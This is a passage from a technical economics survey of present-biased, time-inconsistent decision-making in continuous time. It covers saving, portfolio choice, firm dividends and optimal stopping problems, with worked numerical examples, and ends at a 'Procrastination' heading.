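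$$1=s\int_0^\infty D(t)\,e^{-(s-f'(\bar x))t}\,dt.$$

Under exponential discounting, s cancels and the condition reduces to f′(x̄) = γ, which fixes the steady state. For other discount functions, the condition is one equation in two unknowns, x̄ and s. Here s describes how later selves would react if wealth moved away from x̄, and nothing near the steady state determines it. If each self expects its successors to spend extra wealth quickly, it has little reason to save, and wealth settles at a low level.

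When f becomes less steep as x grows, Karp's condition limits the candidates to an interval. For a mixture of two exponentials, the return at the steady state must satisfy

$$\frac{1}{\int_0^\infty D(t)\,dt}<f'(\bar x)<\gamma(0).$$

With β = 0.7, γ = 0.1 and a present that lasts one month on average, the interval runs from 14.2% to 370% a year. A steady state with a return of 20% requires s = 0.34, and a return of 40% requires s = 1.06. A planner who could commit would keep accumulating until the return fell to 10%. Ekeland and Lazrak prove that if the discount function lies between two exponentials, the return at the steady state lies between their two rates. The indeterminacy therefore disappears as discounting approaches the exponential case.

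A planner who cannot commit can even exhaust a resource. *Non-Constant Discounting in Continuous Time* (Karp 2004), an earlier version of the article, shows that this can happen when a very small stock's growth rate lies between γ and the lower end of the interval. In the example, a fish population that grows by at most 12% a year would die out, although a planner who could commit would preserve it.

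Karp concludes that, at least near the steady state, all selves prefer candidates with a larger stock. Switching to a rule with slightly lower consumption at every level of wealth benefits distant selves because the stock ends up larger. The current self gives up consumption now, but each unit it gives up eventually adds f′(x̄) a year to consumption. At a return of 20%, this is worth 0.2 × 7.025, or about 1.4 units, so the current self gains too. It gains whenever f′(x̄) exceeds 1/∫D(t)dt, which is true throughout the interval. There is no best candidate, because the interval does not include its lower end.

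Barro's consumers with logarithmic utility do reach that outcome, because they take wages and interest rates as given. Karp's planner knows that its successors will consume too much, but less if they inherit less, so it has a perverse incentive to consume more itself. This incentive is weaker for consumers who ignore their effect on prices, and all of them end up better off.

### Whether local solutions extend to all levels of wealth

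Both constructions describe behaviour near a steady state. Karp notes that a candidate rule may be defined only for some levels of wealth, and that requiring rules to cover every level would probably eliminate many candidates. Dan Cao and Iván Werning tested this for savers who earn a constant return.

In discrete time, Cao and Werning compare R with R*, the lower end of Krusell and Smith's range. If R is above R*, wealth grows from every starting level in every Markov equilibrium, and if R is below R*, wealth never grows. When R lies between 1/δ and 1/(βδ), their proof requires constant relative risk aversion with ρ above a threshold below 1, so logarithmic utility (ρ = 1) and all higher values of ρ qualify.

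Suppose R is above R* and some self runs wealth down. Then every richer self must do so too, because a self just below a region of saving would want to save enough to enter it. A very rich self therefore faces a very long decline. Cao and Werning show that some sufficiently rich self would prefer to postpone this decline by holding wealth constant for one period. So no equilibrium in this case can have wealth falling toward a steady state from above, as it does in Krusell and Smith's construction.

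Krusell and Smith's staircases are still equilibria of a modified game with a cap on wealth. This matters for numerical work, which usually imposes such a cap. Cao and Werning show that with a cap, and under the same condition on ρ, saving is certain only up to a fixed fraction of the cap. Researchers should therefore set the cap well above the range of wealth they want to study.

Some multiplicity remains in discrete time. When R is slightly above R*, a continuum of equilibria with staircase rules exists alongside the one in which wealth grows at a constant rate. All of them involve saving, so the direction of saving is still predictable, but if utility is nearly linear, even the direction can be indeterminate. For example, with ρ = 0.27, β = 0.8, δ = 0.97 and R = 1.04, which is just above R*, one equilibrium has saving at every level of wealth and another has dissaving.

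### The random present without noise

The results are sharper in continuous time. Cao and Werning (2016), in *Dynamic Savings Choices with Disagreements*, study the present-future model with certain returns and any finite λ. They count the present value of labour income as part of wealth, so a borrowing limit becomes a positive minimum level of wealth. Whether the person saves depends on how β compares with

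$$\hat\beta=\frac{\gamma}{\mu}\left(1-\frac{\mu-\gamma}{\lambda}\right).$$

Wealth grows if β is above β̂ and falls if β is below it. As λ grows, β̂ approaches γ/μ, so the person saves if μ exceeds γ/β, the same condition as with an instantaneous present.

Whether wealth is accumulated or run down can depend on how long the present lasts. With γ = 5% and μ = 7%, the threshold β̂ is 0.713 when the present averages a month and 0.657 when it averages four years. A person with β = 2/3 and a present averaging a month would therefore run wealth down, while a government with the same β and an average of four years in office would accumulate it.

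Under constant relative risk aversion, the equilibrium is unique whenever β is above β̂. Consumption is a constant fraction of wealth, and that fraction is smaller than μ, so the minimum level of wealth never matters. To prove this, Cao and Werning express consumption and the continuation value relative to wealth, which reduces the model to two differential equations whose solutions they draw as curves in a plane. Every solution other than the constant one leads either to vanishing consumption, which they exclude by definition, as Harris and Laibson do, or to a point where the equilibrium conditions fail.

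Some of those other curves are local solutions of the kind that Krusell and Smith found. They exist when

$$\hat\beta<\beta<1-\frac{\mu-\gamma}{\lambda},$$

and any level of wealth x* can then serve as a stable steady state. Rearranging the two inequalities gives exactly Karp's interval, with μ in place of f′(x̄). So for savers with a constant return, the candidates from Karp's condition and the local solutions of Cao and Werning occur under the same circumstances.

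None of these solutions extends to all levels of wealth. Above x*, each self runs wealth down partly because it expects its successors to do so. This expectation has a limited effect, and at some finite level of wealth the self in control would do just as well by holding wealth constant. A richer self would prefer to save, which would move wealth away from x*, so the solution fails.

When β is below β̂, wealth never grows, but there can be more than one equilibrium. Just above the minimum level of wealth, all equilibria have the same consumption rule. As wealth runs out, consumption falls very steeply but continuously, because the self that spends the last of the wealth will probably still be in control just afterwards and so smooths its own consumption. With an instantaneous present, consumption drops abruptly when wealth runs out.

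As wealth rises from the minimum, there may be a level at which the self in control is indifferent between continuing to dissave and holding wealth constant. Consumption can drop there to the income from wealth, which creates a steady state. Someone with exactly that much wealth keeps it, while someone with slightly less runs it down to the minimum. The same pattern starts again above the steady state.

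Equilibria differ in where they place such drops, and at most one has no drops. The equilibrium is unique if β is close to 1 or λ is close to zero. If the minimum level of wealth is zero, there can be a continuum of equilibria, because nothing determines where the pattern begins. The sawtooth equilibria of Laibson and Maxted have the same feature in discrete time.

### Present bias that varies with spending

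With a constant β, a person with constant relative risk aversion never switches between saving and dissaving as wealth changes. Cao and Werning obtain more varied behaviour by letting β depend on consumption. They give the person one utility function for the present and another for the future, and define β(c) as the ratio of future to present marginal utility.

If present bias is weaker at high consumption, β(c) can cross β̂ from below. Poor people may then run down their wealth while rich people save, creating a poverty trap. The effect reinforces itself, because a self is more willing to save if it expects future selves to preserve the wealth. Easier borrowing can worsen the trap by letting wealth fall to levels where the bias is strong. People somewhat above those levels who used to save may then start to dissave.

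If present bias instead grows with spending, wealth can converge to a single level, whether it starts above or below that level. Cao and Werning suggest that this describes governments that spend a larger share of their budgets on favoured groups as those budgets grow.

### How far the uniqueness theorem reaches

Harris and Laibson say in their abstract that their model resolves the problem of multiple equilibria under time-inconsistent preferences, even with an infinite horizon. Their theorem supports this only for Markov-perfect equilibria with an instantaneous present. In 2007 Karp described uniqueness with a present of positive length as an open question. Cao and Werning have since answered it for riskless returns and constant relative risk aversion. In that case the equilibrium is unique if the person saves, but not always if the person dissaves.

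Harris and Laibson claim, without proof, that equilibrium is unique when λ is large but finite. Their claim concerns random returns, so the multiple dissaving equilibria do not contradict it.

In discrete time, diminishing returns leave more room for multiple equilibria. Cao and Werning's numerical explorations suggest that some of the local constructions extend to all levels of wealth when the return lies inside Krusell and Smith's range.

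In that setting, an instantaneous present still makes a difference. Harris and Laibson's theorem assumes a constant average return, but the substitute's main utility function depends only on u and β, so the same argument works with diminishing returns as long as no borrowing limit binds. Suppose output is A√x, with ρ = ½, β = 0.7 and γ = 0.1. The time-consistent substitute consumes 20% of its capital each year. Dividing by ψ = 0.4 gives the present-biased consumer's rate, 50%. Capital settles where output is half the capital stock, and the marginal return there is 25%.

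Karp's condition alone would allow a steady state with any return above γ/β, which is 14.3% here. The substitute's problem has a single value function, which selects the steady state at 25%. All the selves would be better off near 14.3%, with about three times as much capital as at 25%, but no equilibrium leads there.

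## Stochastic problems: consumption and portfolio choice

With random returns, the volatility of wealth adds the usual second-order term to Karp's equation, and the extra term K becomes an expectation because later selves' wealth is uncertain. Random returns also raise the question of how much of their wealth a present-biased person puts at risk.

Suppose the person has no labour income and divides their wealth between a safe asset with return r and a risky asset with expected return μ and volatility σ. If θ is the share in the risky asset, wealth changes by

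$$dx=\big[(r+\theta(\mu-r))\,x-c\big]dt+\theta\sigma x\,dz.$$

Merton solved this problem for exponential discounting in 1969 and 1971, and most of the work on other discount functions starts from his solution.

### An equation for every future date

To calculate K, one needs the expected utility of consumption at every later date. Björk, Khapko and Murgoci (2016), in *Time Inconsistent Stochastic Control in Continuous Time*, treat each of these expectations as an unknown function with its own equation. Suppose the problem ends at date T, when the person receives utility F(x) from any remaining wealth. Let m_s(t, x) be the expected utility of consumption at date s for someone who has wealth x at date t, and let n(t, x) be the expected utility of final wealth. For any function f of date and wealth, let

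$$\mathcal A f=f_t+\big[(r+\theta(\mu-r))x-c\big]f_x+\tfrac12\theta^2\sigma^2x^2f_{xx}$$

be its expected rate of change, where subscripts t and x denote slopes. The value w(t, x) to the self in control then satisfies

$$0=\max_{c,\theta}\big\{u(c)+\mathcal A w\big\}+\int_t^T D'(s-t)\,m_s(t,x)\,ds+D'(T-t)\,n(t,x),$$

with w(T, x) = F(x). The expectations satisfy

$$\mathcal A m_s=0,\quad m_s(s,x)=u(c(s,x)),\qquad\qquad \mathcal A n=0,\quad n(T,x)=F(x),$$

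where the equilibrium rule determines c and θ.

The first equation determines what the self in control does. As time passes, every future date comes closer, and the next self gives it more weight than the current self does. This raises w. The current self does not share the change in weights, so the two terms containing D′, which is negative, remove the increase. Under exponential discounting, D′ = −γD, so the two terms add up to −γw and the equation is the ordinary Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation.

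The other equations determine the expectations. A correct forecast of utility at date s has an expected rate of change of zero, and when date s arrives, it equals the utility of the person's consumption at that date. The equations have to be solved together because the forecasts depend on the equilibrium rule and the rule depends on w.

The full version, which Björk and colleagues call the extended Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman system, also covers other sources of time-inconsistency. One of its functions tracks expected final wealth, which matters for an investor who dislikes variance in that wealth. Variance involves the square of an expectation, so such an investor's plans are time-inconsistent even without discounting. When discounting is the only source of inconsistency, the system does not need this function.

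Two earlier papers had solved parts of the problem. Marín-Solano and Navas (2009), in *Consumption and Portfolio Rules for Time-Inconsistent Investors*, extended Karp's derivation to random returns and a fixed final date. If final wealth yields no utility, their equation is the same as the one above. Ekeland and Pirvu (2007), in *Investment and Consumption without Commitment*, extended Ekeland and Lazrak's definition of equilibrium in the same way and showed that two functions are still enough when the discount function is a mixture of two exponentials, as it is for the random present.

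### What the system proves

Björk and colleagues derive their system informally and then prove that any sufficiently smooth solution is an equilibrium, but they do not prove that every equilibrium solves the system. They call the existence and uniqueness of solutions "very much an open problem".

Later work has partly filled this gap. He and Zhou list several proofs of existence and uniqueness, but most assume that the person's choices do not affect volatility. Portfolio choice violates this assumption, because the volatility of wealth is θσx and the person chooses θ. Ekeland and Pirvu prove existence for an investor with constant relative risk aversion, but only if the final date is near or discounting is close to exponential. In practice, researchers guess the form of the solution and check that it satisfies the equations.

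Björk and colleagues also show that every equilibrium is the optimal plan of some time-consistent person with a different objective. As with Karp's planner, one must know the equilibrium to write down this objective.

### A portfolio with an instantaneous present

With an instantaneous present, w = βv, and the self in control chooses the risky share that maximises

$$\beta\Big[\theta(\mu-r)\,x\,v'+\tfrac12\theta^2\sigma^2x^2\,v''\Big].$$

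The first term is the gain from a higher expected return, and the second is the cost of risk, since v″ is negative. β multiplies both, so it has no direct effect on the choice. The solution is

$$\theta=\frac{\mu-r}{\sigma^2}\cdot\frac{-v'}{x\,v''}.$$

Present bias could still affect θ indirectly, by changing the curvature of v. Under constant relative risk aversion and without labour income, it does not. Consumption is proportional to wealth with or without the bias, so v is always a constant times x^(1−ρ)/(1−ρ), and −v′/(xv″) is always 1/ρ. The share is therefore Merton's:

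$$\theta=\frac{\mu-r}{\rho\sigma^2}.$$

With a safe return of 2%, a risky return of 6%, σ = 0.17 and ρ = 2, the person puts 0.04/0.0578 = 0.69 of their wealth into the risky asset. The portfolio has an expected return of 4.77% and a volatility of 11.8%, so its risk-adjusted return is 3.38%. With γ = 5%, the adjusted discount rate γ̃ is 8.38%. The earlier formula then gives annual consumption of 8.38/2 = 4.2% of wealth without present bias and 8.38/1.667 = 5.0% with β = 2/3.

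| | Share in the risky asset | Wealth consumed per year | Expected growth of wealth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No present bias | 0.69 | 4.2% | 0.6% |
| β = 2/3, sophisticated | 0.69 | 5.0% | −0.3% |
| β = 2/3, fully naive | 0.69 | 5.1% | −0.4% |

Over 30 years, the sophisticated person's wealth is expected to shrink by 8%, while an unbiased person's is expected to grow by 19%. The sophisticated person therefore ends up with 22% less money in the risky asset on average, even though both invest the same share of their wealth in it.

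The result does not depend on the present being instantaneous. For any discount function that is a mixture of two exponentials, Ekeland and Pirvu find the same share θ, and a consumption fraction α that solves

$$\frac1\alpha=\int_0^\infty D(t)\,e^{(1-\rho)(\bar r-\alpha)t}\,dt,\qquad \bar r=r+\frac{(\mu-r)^2}{2\rho\sigma^2}.$$

Here r̄ is the risk-adjusted return on the chosen portfolio. When the present lasts one month on average, α is 5.028%, compared with 5.030% in the limit.

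### When present bias does change risk-taking

*Periodic portfolio selection with quasi-hyperbolic discounting* (Hamaguchi and Tse, 2024) lists several papers with the same result and explains why it is unsurprising. In Merton's problem, people get utility only from consumption. The portfolio affects what they can afford later, so its gains and losses both lie in the future, and β reduces the weight on both equally.

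If an investor cares only about wealth at a fixed final date T and consumes nothing before then, discounting does not affect the portfolio, whatever the utility function. Marín-Solano and Navas show that the discount function only multiplies the investor's value at time t by D(T−t), which is the same for every portfolio.

The share can change if relative risk aversion is not constant. Marín-Solano and Navas study exponential utility, u(c) = −e^(−ac)/a, under which a person's willingness to bet a given sum does not depend on their wealth. The amount in the risky asset is then

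$$\theta x=\frac{\mu-r}{a\,b(t)\,\sigma^2},$$

where b(t) depends only on the safe return and the time left. Neither wealth nor the discount function appears in this formula. An investor who holds 69,000 in the risky asset out of wealth of 100,000 would hold the same 69,000 if overspending had reduced their wealth to 80,000. The share would then be 86% instead of 69%.

Marín-Solano and Navas conclude that the portfolio rule depends on discounting under exponential utility. But two investors with the same wealth and the same time left would hold the same portfolio, however they discounted the future. Present bias doesn't affect the amount of money at risk, and it changes the share of wealth at risk only because it changes how much wealth the investor has. Under constant relative risk aversion, the bias affects the amount but not the share.

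Labour income does not necessarily change the result either. If no borrowing limit ever binds, a present-biased household's v is a rescaled version of an exponential household's, as in Maxted's model. Rescaling leaves −v′/(xv″) unchanged, so the two households choose the same θ if they have the same wealth and income. This no longer holds when a borrowing limit binds, as in Harris and Laibson's model with labour income, where a present-biased person with little wealth may want to gamble.

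Present bias directly affects portfolio choice when investment results yield utility immediately. Hamaguchi and Tse model a fund manager whose performance is assessed at regular intervals, such as once a year. The manager compares the portfolio's value with a benchmark based on its value at the last assessment. Utility is S-shaped, so the manager is risk-averse about gains but risk-seeking about losses. β multiplies the utility from every assessment after the next one. Today's portfolio affects both the next assessment, which has full weight, and later ones, which have reduced weight, so β no longer cancels.

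S-shaped utility makes the manager gamble after losses and play safe after gains, which produces negatively skewed risk, where modest gains are likely but a large loss is possible. A present-biased manager takes more of this risk than an unbiased one when investment prospects are good, and less when they are bad. This is probably because good prospects make it valuable to carry wealth into later periods, which discourages gambling, and present bias weakens this effect. When prospects are so bad that the manager expects later assessments to go poorly, carrying wealth forward becomes a disadvantage, and present bias weakens the motive to gamble it away.

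In Hamaguchi and Tse's model, sophisticated managers take more negatively skewed risk than naive ones, so foresight does not make them more prudent. The model has fixed assessment dates instead of a present of random length. Because performance depends on the portfolio's past and current values, and S-shaped utility makes it hard to know in advance where the value function is concave, Hamaguchi and Tse do not use the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation. They find the best return for a single period and then look for a value of the future that is consistent with it.

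### What a final date reveals

If the problem has a final date T, one can solve it backwards from w(T, x) = F(x). Marín-Solano and Navas do this for logarithmic utility. If final wealth yields no utility, sophisticated and naive people consume the same fraction of their wealth, which is one divided by the area under the discount function up to the final date.

With an infinite horizon, this behaviour looks like that of an unbiased person with a higher discount rate. But Marín-Solano and Navas show that when there is a final date, no constant discount rate reproduces it. The table gives an example with an instantaneous present, γ = 5% and β = 2/3.

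| Years left | Wealth consumed per year, no bias | Wealth consumed per year, β = 2/3 | Discount rate at which an unbiased person would consume as much as the biased one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12.7% | 19.1% | 14.7% |
| 30 | 6.4% | 9.7% | 9.0% |
| 100 | 5.0% | 7.6% | 7.5% |
| No final date | 5.0% | 7.5% | 7.5% |

The biased person always consumes one and a half times as much as the unbiased person with the same γ. As the end of the planning horizon approaches, time discounting matters less and everyone consumes a large fraction of their wealth, so an exponential discounter would need an ever higher discount rate to match the biased person's consumption. An observer who assumed exponential discounting would therefore conclude that the biased person was becoming less patient with age. In principle, the observer could infer β from this pattern, but they would have to know the person's planning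 horizon and how much the person cares about leaving an inheritance.

### What replaces the final date

With an infinite horizon, a stationary rule depends only on wealth, which simplifies the problem. But there is no final value to work backwards from, so one needs another way to exclude explosive solutions. Harris and Laibson use bounds on the value functions. Björk and colleagues require that the expected value of everything after date T, as judged by a self at any fixed date, go to zero as T grows.

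In the portfolio example, this value shrinks by 3.4% a year, so the condition holds. It would fail for the second root of the equation for α in the one-asset problem, where the person consumes at a rate of about ten times their wealth a year.

Ekeland and Pirvu also require the discounted marginal value of wealth to go to zero. Even without present bias, their conditions are weaker than Merton's. With the two assets above and ρ = ½, Merton's condition requires a discount rate above 5.2%, but an equilibrium exists at any rate above 3.8%. Between these rates, the usual proof that the rule is optimal does not work, but the rule still meets the conditions for an equilibrium.

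These conditions can have more than one solution. Ekeland and Pirvu give an example with two equilibria that have the same risky share but different consumption. They highlight this result again in a companion paper, *On a Non-Standard Stochastic Control Problem* (2008).

The example requires extreme parameters. In a similar case with the same two assets, ρ is 0.3, γ is 6.86%, β is 0.04 and the present lasts fifty years on average. The person can then consume either 2.0% or 2.4% of wealth a year in equilibrium. Every self would be better off at 2.0%, but no self can bring about that equilibrium alone.

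This does not contradict Harris and Laibson's uniqueness theorem, because an unbiased person with the same γ could obtain infinite expected utility here, which they rule out by assumption. The present also lasts much longer than an instant, and 1 − β is much greater than ρ, so there is no substitute consumer.

### Profitable deviations that the usual test misses

Ekeland and Pirvu, like Björk and colleagues, use the equilibrium test described earlier, in which a self's gain from deviating for a short time ε, divided by ε, must not have a positive limit as ε goes to zero. He and Zhou point out that a deviation with a gain of ε² passes this test, because ε²/ε goes to zero, even though the self would gain from the deviation however short it was.

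Such deviations exist in saving problems. Take a self that uses the expected discount function of the random present, and suppose it could control consumption for a whole day. By the end of the day its present may already have ended, so it gives less weight to consumption at that time than the self then in control would. After a time s, its net gain from saving one more unit is approximately

$$\lambda\beta\,(v'-w')\,s.$$

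This is positive because v′ is greater than w′. After one day, with β = 2/3 and a present that lasts one month on average, it is about 1% of the marginal utility of consumption. The self would therefore follow the equilibrium rule at first and then consume slightly less than the rule prescribes. Both the disagreement and the best adjustment grow in proportion to s, so the total gain is proportional to ε³, which is tiny for small ε but never zero.

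Huang and Zhou (2019) and He and Jiang (2019) therefore propose a stricter definition, called strong equilibrium. It requires that for every possible deviation there is some length of time below which deviating never makes the current self better off. He and Zhou call the usual definition weak.

According to their survey, Huang and Zhou prove that a strong equilibrium exists, under certain conditions, when a person influences random moves between a finite number of states. He and Jiang find no strong equilibrium in several standard portfolio problems, including Ekeland and Pirvu's. They propose an intermediate definition, regular equilibrium, and such equilibria do exist in those problems. The strong definition also depends on which deviations are allowed, while the weak one is the same whether the self can vary its action during the interval or must keep it constant.

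The lack of a strong equilibrium does not undermine Harris and Laibson's main version of the game, in which each self keeps control for its whole present. The equilibrium test in that version compares the total payoff from following the rule with that from any alternative, so it counts even small gains from deviating. For the discount function of the random present, the objection therefore applies only to the version with a new self at every instant.

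### Present bias in a firm's dividends

*Value Maximization under Stochastic Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting* applies the random present to a firm that pays steady running costs and earns money in unpredictable bursts, as a company that depends on inventions or discoveries might. Its managers decide when to pay dividends and when to raise new capital, and they maximise expected discounted dividends minus the cost of new capital. Each unit of capital costs more than one unit to raise, and the firm's cash reserve can never fall below zero.

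In equilibrium, the managers pay out any cash above an upper barrier and raise just enough capital to keep the reserve from falling below a lower one. Keeping more cash reduces the need for expensive capital later, but much of that benefit arrives after the present ends. Present-biased managers therefore set the upper barrier lower, pay dividends sooner and reduce the value of the firm. The upper barrier falls further if β is lower or if the present tends to end sooner.

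The managers care about money and not about smoothing consumption, so ρ is effectively zero. The condition 1 − β < ρ then fails for any β below 1, so the uniqueness proof based on the substitute consumer does not apply. The model instead keeps a present of positive average length, and its equilibrium still has an explicit formula.

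## Problems in which the agent chooses when to stop

Some actions can be taken only once, such as closing a mine, building on a plot of land or finishing an unpleasant task, whereas a saver who consumes too much today can consume slightly less tomorrow. In these stopping problems, the current self can either act now or leave the decision to later selves. The value functions v and w still measure what each option is worth, but treating the present as instantaneous is a much poorer approximation here than in saving problems, and some stopping problems have no equilibrium of the usual kind.

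### Choosing an end date when nothing is random

In *Non-constant discounting in finite horizon*, Marin-Solano and Navas (2009) derived a dynamic programming equation for sophisticated agents whose problem has an end date, including those who choose the date themselves. They applied it to Strotz's cake-eating problem and to a saving problem.

Suppose a saver earns a return μ on wealth x and receives a final payoff F(x) on stopping. Stopping slightly later brings a little more utility from consumption and changes the wealth left at the end, but it also delays the final payoff. A self for whom the end is s years away gains from a later date as long as

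$$u(c)+(\mu x-c)\,F'(x)>\gamma(s)\,F(x),$$

where γ(s) is the discount rate at delay s. A self that fixes the date far in advance uses the low rate for long delays. The self in control when the date arrives uses γ(0), which is much higher. Selves can therefore disagree about the end date even if they agree about everything before it.

The disagreement is easiest to see with a tree that yields nothing until someone fells it. Suppose its value rises by the same amount every year, so its growth rate at age a is 1/a. Someone who discounts at 5% fells it after 20 years, when its growth rate has fallen to 5%. Now let β = 0.7 and the present last one month on average. The initial discount rate is then 0.05 + 12 × 0.3 = 3.65, or 365%, a year. A sophisticated owner fells the tree when its growth rate falls to that level, after 100 days. Each self would prefer to wait 20 years but knows that its successors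 would not wait that long.

A naive owner keeps planning to fell the tree at 20 years. This owner multiplies the payoff from waiting by a one-off factor of 0.7, but while the tree is young, the growth ahead more than makes up for that reduction. At seven and a half years it no longer does, and the owner fells the tree immediately.

In Strotz's problem, nothing is left at the end, so the final payoff is zero and the discount rate drops out of the condition. The date still matters if staying in business is costly. Suppose a mine holds 10 units of ore, extraction at the rate c yields utility 2√c, and keeping the mine open costs 1 unit of utility a year. Holding back a little ore keeps the mine open slightly longer, by 1/c years per unit. An unbiased owner is indifferent to doing so when

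$$u'(c)=\frac{u(c)-1}{c}.$$

A sophisticated owner with an instantaneous present multiplies the right-hand side by β, as the last self does before wealth runs out in the saving problem. With γ = 5% and β = 0.7, the equation for v gives these results:

| Owner | Rate of extraction at the end | Years until the mine closes |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 1.00 | 6.9 |
| Naive | 2.04 | 3.4 |
| Sophisticated | 3.06 | 2.4 |

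The naive owner at first expects the mine to last 6.9 years. If the present had any positive length, all three owners would extract at a rate of 1 at the very end. But if it were very short, the biased owners would slow down only just before the ore ran out, as biased savers do when their wealth runs out.

### An investment with a one-off reward

Uncertainty gives people another reason to wait. Grenadier and Wang (2005), in *Investment under Uncertainty and Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, consider an entrepreneur who can pay a cost I, at any time, for a project worth x. The entrepreneur is risk-neutral, cannot sell the opportunity, and discounts money using Harris and Laibson's random present. Suppose that x has no trend:

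$$dx=\sigma x\,dz.$$

Even an unbiased entrepreneur does not invest as soon as x exceeds I. The project may become more valuable, and if it becomes less valuable, the entrepreneur can decline to invest. This gives the opportunity an option value, which the entrepreneur gives up by investing.

Suppose all selves invest once x reaches a threshold x*. Below it, the continuation value satisfies

$$\gamma v=\tfrac12\sigma^2x^2v'',\qquad\text{so}\qquad v(x)=\left(\frac{x}{x^*}\right)^{b_1}(x^*-I),$$

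where b₁ is the positive root of ½σ²b(b−1) = γ. The current value satisfies

$$(\gamma+\lambda)\,w=\tfrac12\sigma^2x^2w''+\lambda\beta v.$$

One solution is βv. To this one can add a multiple of x to the power b₂, where b₂ is the positive root of ½σ²b(b−1) = γ + λ. Since investing at x* yields x* − I at full weight, the multiple must make up the difference between β and 1:

$$w(x)=\left[\beta\left(\frac{x}{x^*}\right)^{b_1}+(1-\beta)\left(\frac{x}{x^*}\right)^{b_2}\right](x^*-I).$$

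The threshold follows from smooth pasting, the requirement that the value of waiting and the value of investing have the same slope where they meet. The payoff x − I has a slope of 1, so w′(x*) = 1, which gives

$$x^*=\frac{B}{B-1}\,I,\qquad B=\beta b_1+(1-\beta)b_2.$$

To confirm that this is an equilibrium, hold the successors' threshold fixed and check both ways in which a self could deviate. Below x*, it could invest early. But w is a sum of two convex functions and touches the straight line x − I at x*, so it lies above that line everywhere else, and waiting is better. Above x*, the self could wait. Its successors would invest as soon as they took over, so a short wait costs it

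$$\big[\gamma+\lambda(1-\beta)\big](x-I)$$

per unit of time. This is the initial discount rate times the payoff, which is always positive. No self gains by deviating, whatever stopping rule it uses during its present.

A naive self wrongly expects its successors to invest at the unbiased threshold. Grenadier and Wang's equation for the naive self's own threshold has no explicit solution but is easy to solve numerically. The table shows thresholds as multiples of the cost, for γ = 0.05, σ = 0.2 and β = 0.7.

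| λ | Average present | Sophisticated | Naive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Never ends | 1.86 | 1.86 |
| 1 | One year | 1.35 | 1.43 |
| 12 | One month | 1.12 | 1.31 |
| 365 | One day | 1.02 | 1.27 |
| ∞ | An instant | 1.00 | 1.26 |

As the length of the present shrinks to zero, the sophisticated entrepreneur's option value vanishes, so the entrepreneur invests as soon as the project is worth more than it costs. A self that waited would trade a reward it weights fully for one it weights by β, and it could not rely on later selves to wait until the project was worth more.

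A one-month present is not close to this limit. When λ is large, the premium over cost that the entrepreneur requires is approximately

$$\frac{x^*}{I}-1\approx\frac{\sigma}{(1-\beta)\sqrt{2\lambda}}.$$

To halve the premium, the present must be a quarter as long. In the saving problem, halving the present halves the error, and a month is already short enough for most purposes. The difference arises because a self can wait for a better price during its own present without having its reward discounted by β. Over a short time t, prices typically move by an amount proportional to √t, which is much larger than t. A shorter present also reduces the consumption that takes place during it, but not the size of a one-off reward.

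### Why foresight hurts this investor

Grenadier and Wang prove that the sophisticated entrepreneur always invests before the naive one, who invests before the unbiased one. To explain this order, they first suppose that there are finitely many selves. The last self has no successors, so it waits for the unbiased threshold. The second-to-last self knows this, so it faces the same problem that a naive self believes it faces. Each earlier self invests sooner than the next one because more of its successors will act against its wishes. With a one-month present, the last self's threshold is 1.86 times the cost, the second-to-last self's is 1.31 times, and the third-to-last self's is 1.28 times. The thresholds of still earlier selves fall toward 1.12 times the cost.

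The loss is large. If a project is currently worth exactly what it costs, the opportunity to invest in it, judged by v and again with a one-month present, is worth 23% of the cost to an unbiased entrepreneur, 17% to a naive one and 10% to a sophisticated one. The naive entrepreneur does better than the sophisticated one because wrongly expecting future selves to be patient makes waiting seem more attractive.

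Grenadier and Wang suggest that this could help explain overbuilding by "merchant builders", who put up standard offices and sell them on completion. They assume that individuals and small partnerships are more prone to present bias than large firms. In their model, merchant builders build too early if they are present-biased, but the article does not test whether real ones are.

### Rewards that arrive over time

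The result reverses if the developer keeps the building and collects rent. Suppose the project pays p a year forever, where p follows the same trendless process as x did. The self that invests pays the whole cost during its own present, but most of the income comes later. It values the income at

$$\left[\frac{\beta}{\gamma}+\frac{1-\beta}{\gamma+\lambda}\right]p,$$

compared with p/γ for an unbiased investor. Grenadier and Wang find that both biased types now invest later than the unbiased one, and that the naive type waits longest. If the income lasts for only a limited number of years, there is a length at which the sophisticated and unbiased investors act at the same time. With shorter income streams the sophisticated investor acts earlier, and with longer ones later.

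The smooth-pasting threshold for the sophisticated investor is

$$p^*=\frac{B\,I}{\beta(b_1-1)/\gamma+(1-\beta)(b_2-1)/(\gamma+\lambda)}.$$

With the parameters used above and a present of one year, p* is 21% of the cost, so in the supposed equilibrium a self invests when the available income is 25% of the cost a year. But that self would gain by waiting briefly. It would lose income at a rate of 25% of the cost a year while postponing a payment that it discounts at an initial rate of 0.05 + 0.3 = 35% a year, and it expects a successor to make the payment soon.

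Tan, Wei and Zhou (2018) analyse this kind of failure in *Failure of Smooth Pasting Principle and Nonexistence of Equilibrium Stopping Rules*. Their agent chooses when to pay a lump sum to end a running cost. This is the same problem as choosing when to invest to gain an income, because income forgone before the investment is a running cost. They allow any discount function that is a weighted average of exponentials, including the expected discount function of the random present.

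Their equilibrium has to pass two tests. Where the rule says to wait, waiting must be at least as good as stopping, and where it says to stop, continuing for a short time must not help. In ordinary stopping problems, a threshold found by smooth pasting passes both tests under mild conditions, so economists often skip the second. For the project with a flow of income, the second test requires

$$p^*\ge\big[\gamma+\lambda(1-\beta)\big]\,I.$$

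An unbiased investor always meets this condition. In the example, a biased investor meets it only if the present lasts at least 2.8 years on average. The condition fails for a biased investor once the present is short enough, whatever the other parameters, because the right-hand side grows in proportion to λ while p* grows only in proportion to √λ.

Choosing another threshold does not help. If the threshold were higher than p*, a self just below it would prefer to invest immediately, and if it were low enough to prevent this, some selves above it would prefer to wait. Tan and colleagues prove that no stopping rule of any kind is an equilibrium in their real-option problem whenever smooth pasting fails. This can happen even when the project's value, its costs and the investor's utility are all smooth, so stronger regularity assumptions would not restore an equilibrium.

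Grenadier and Wang knew that an equilibrium might not exist, so they restricted the parameters to those for which each self prefers investing to having a successor invest immediately. This condition is stricter than necessary, because a self cannot hand over control at will. In the example, it would require a present of about 16 years. Their result for flow payoffs therefore has little bearing on a sophisticated person whose present lasts a day.

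A naive investor always has a best choice, because the investor's beliefs about future selves do not depend on what those selves actually do. When the present lasts one month, the naive investor waits until a year's income is 3.8 times the project's cost, while an unbiased investor invests once it reaches 9% of the cost. In the limit as the present shrinks to an instant, the naive investor never invests.

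### Procrastination

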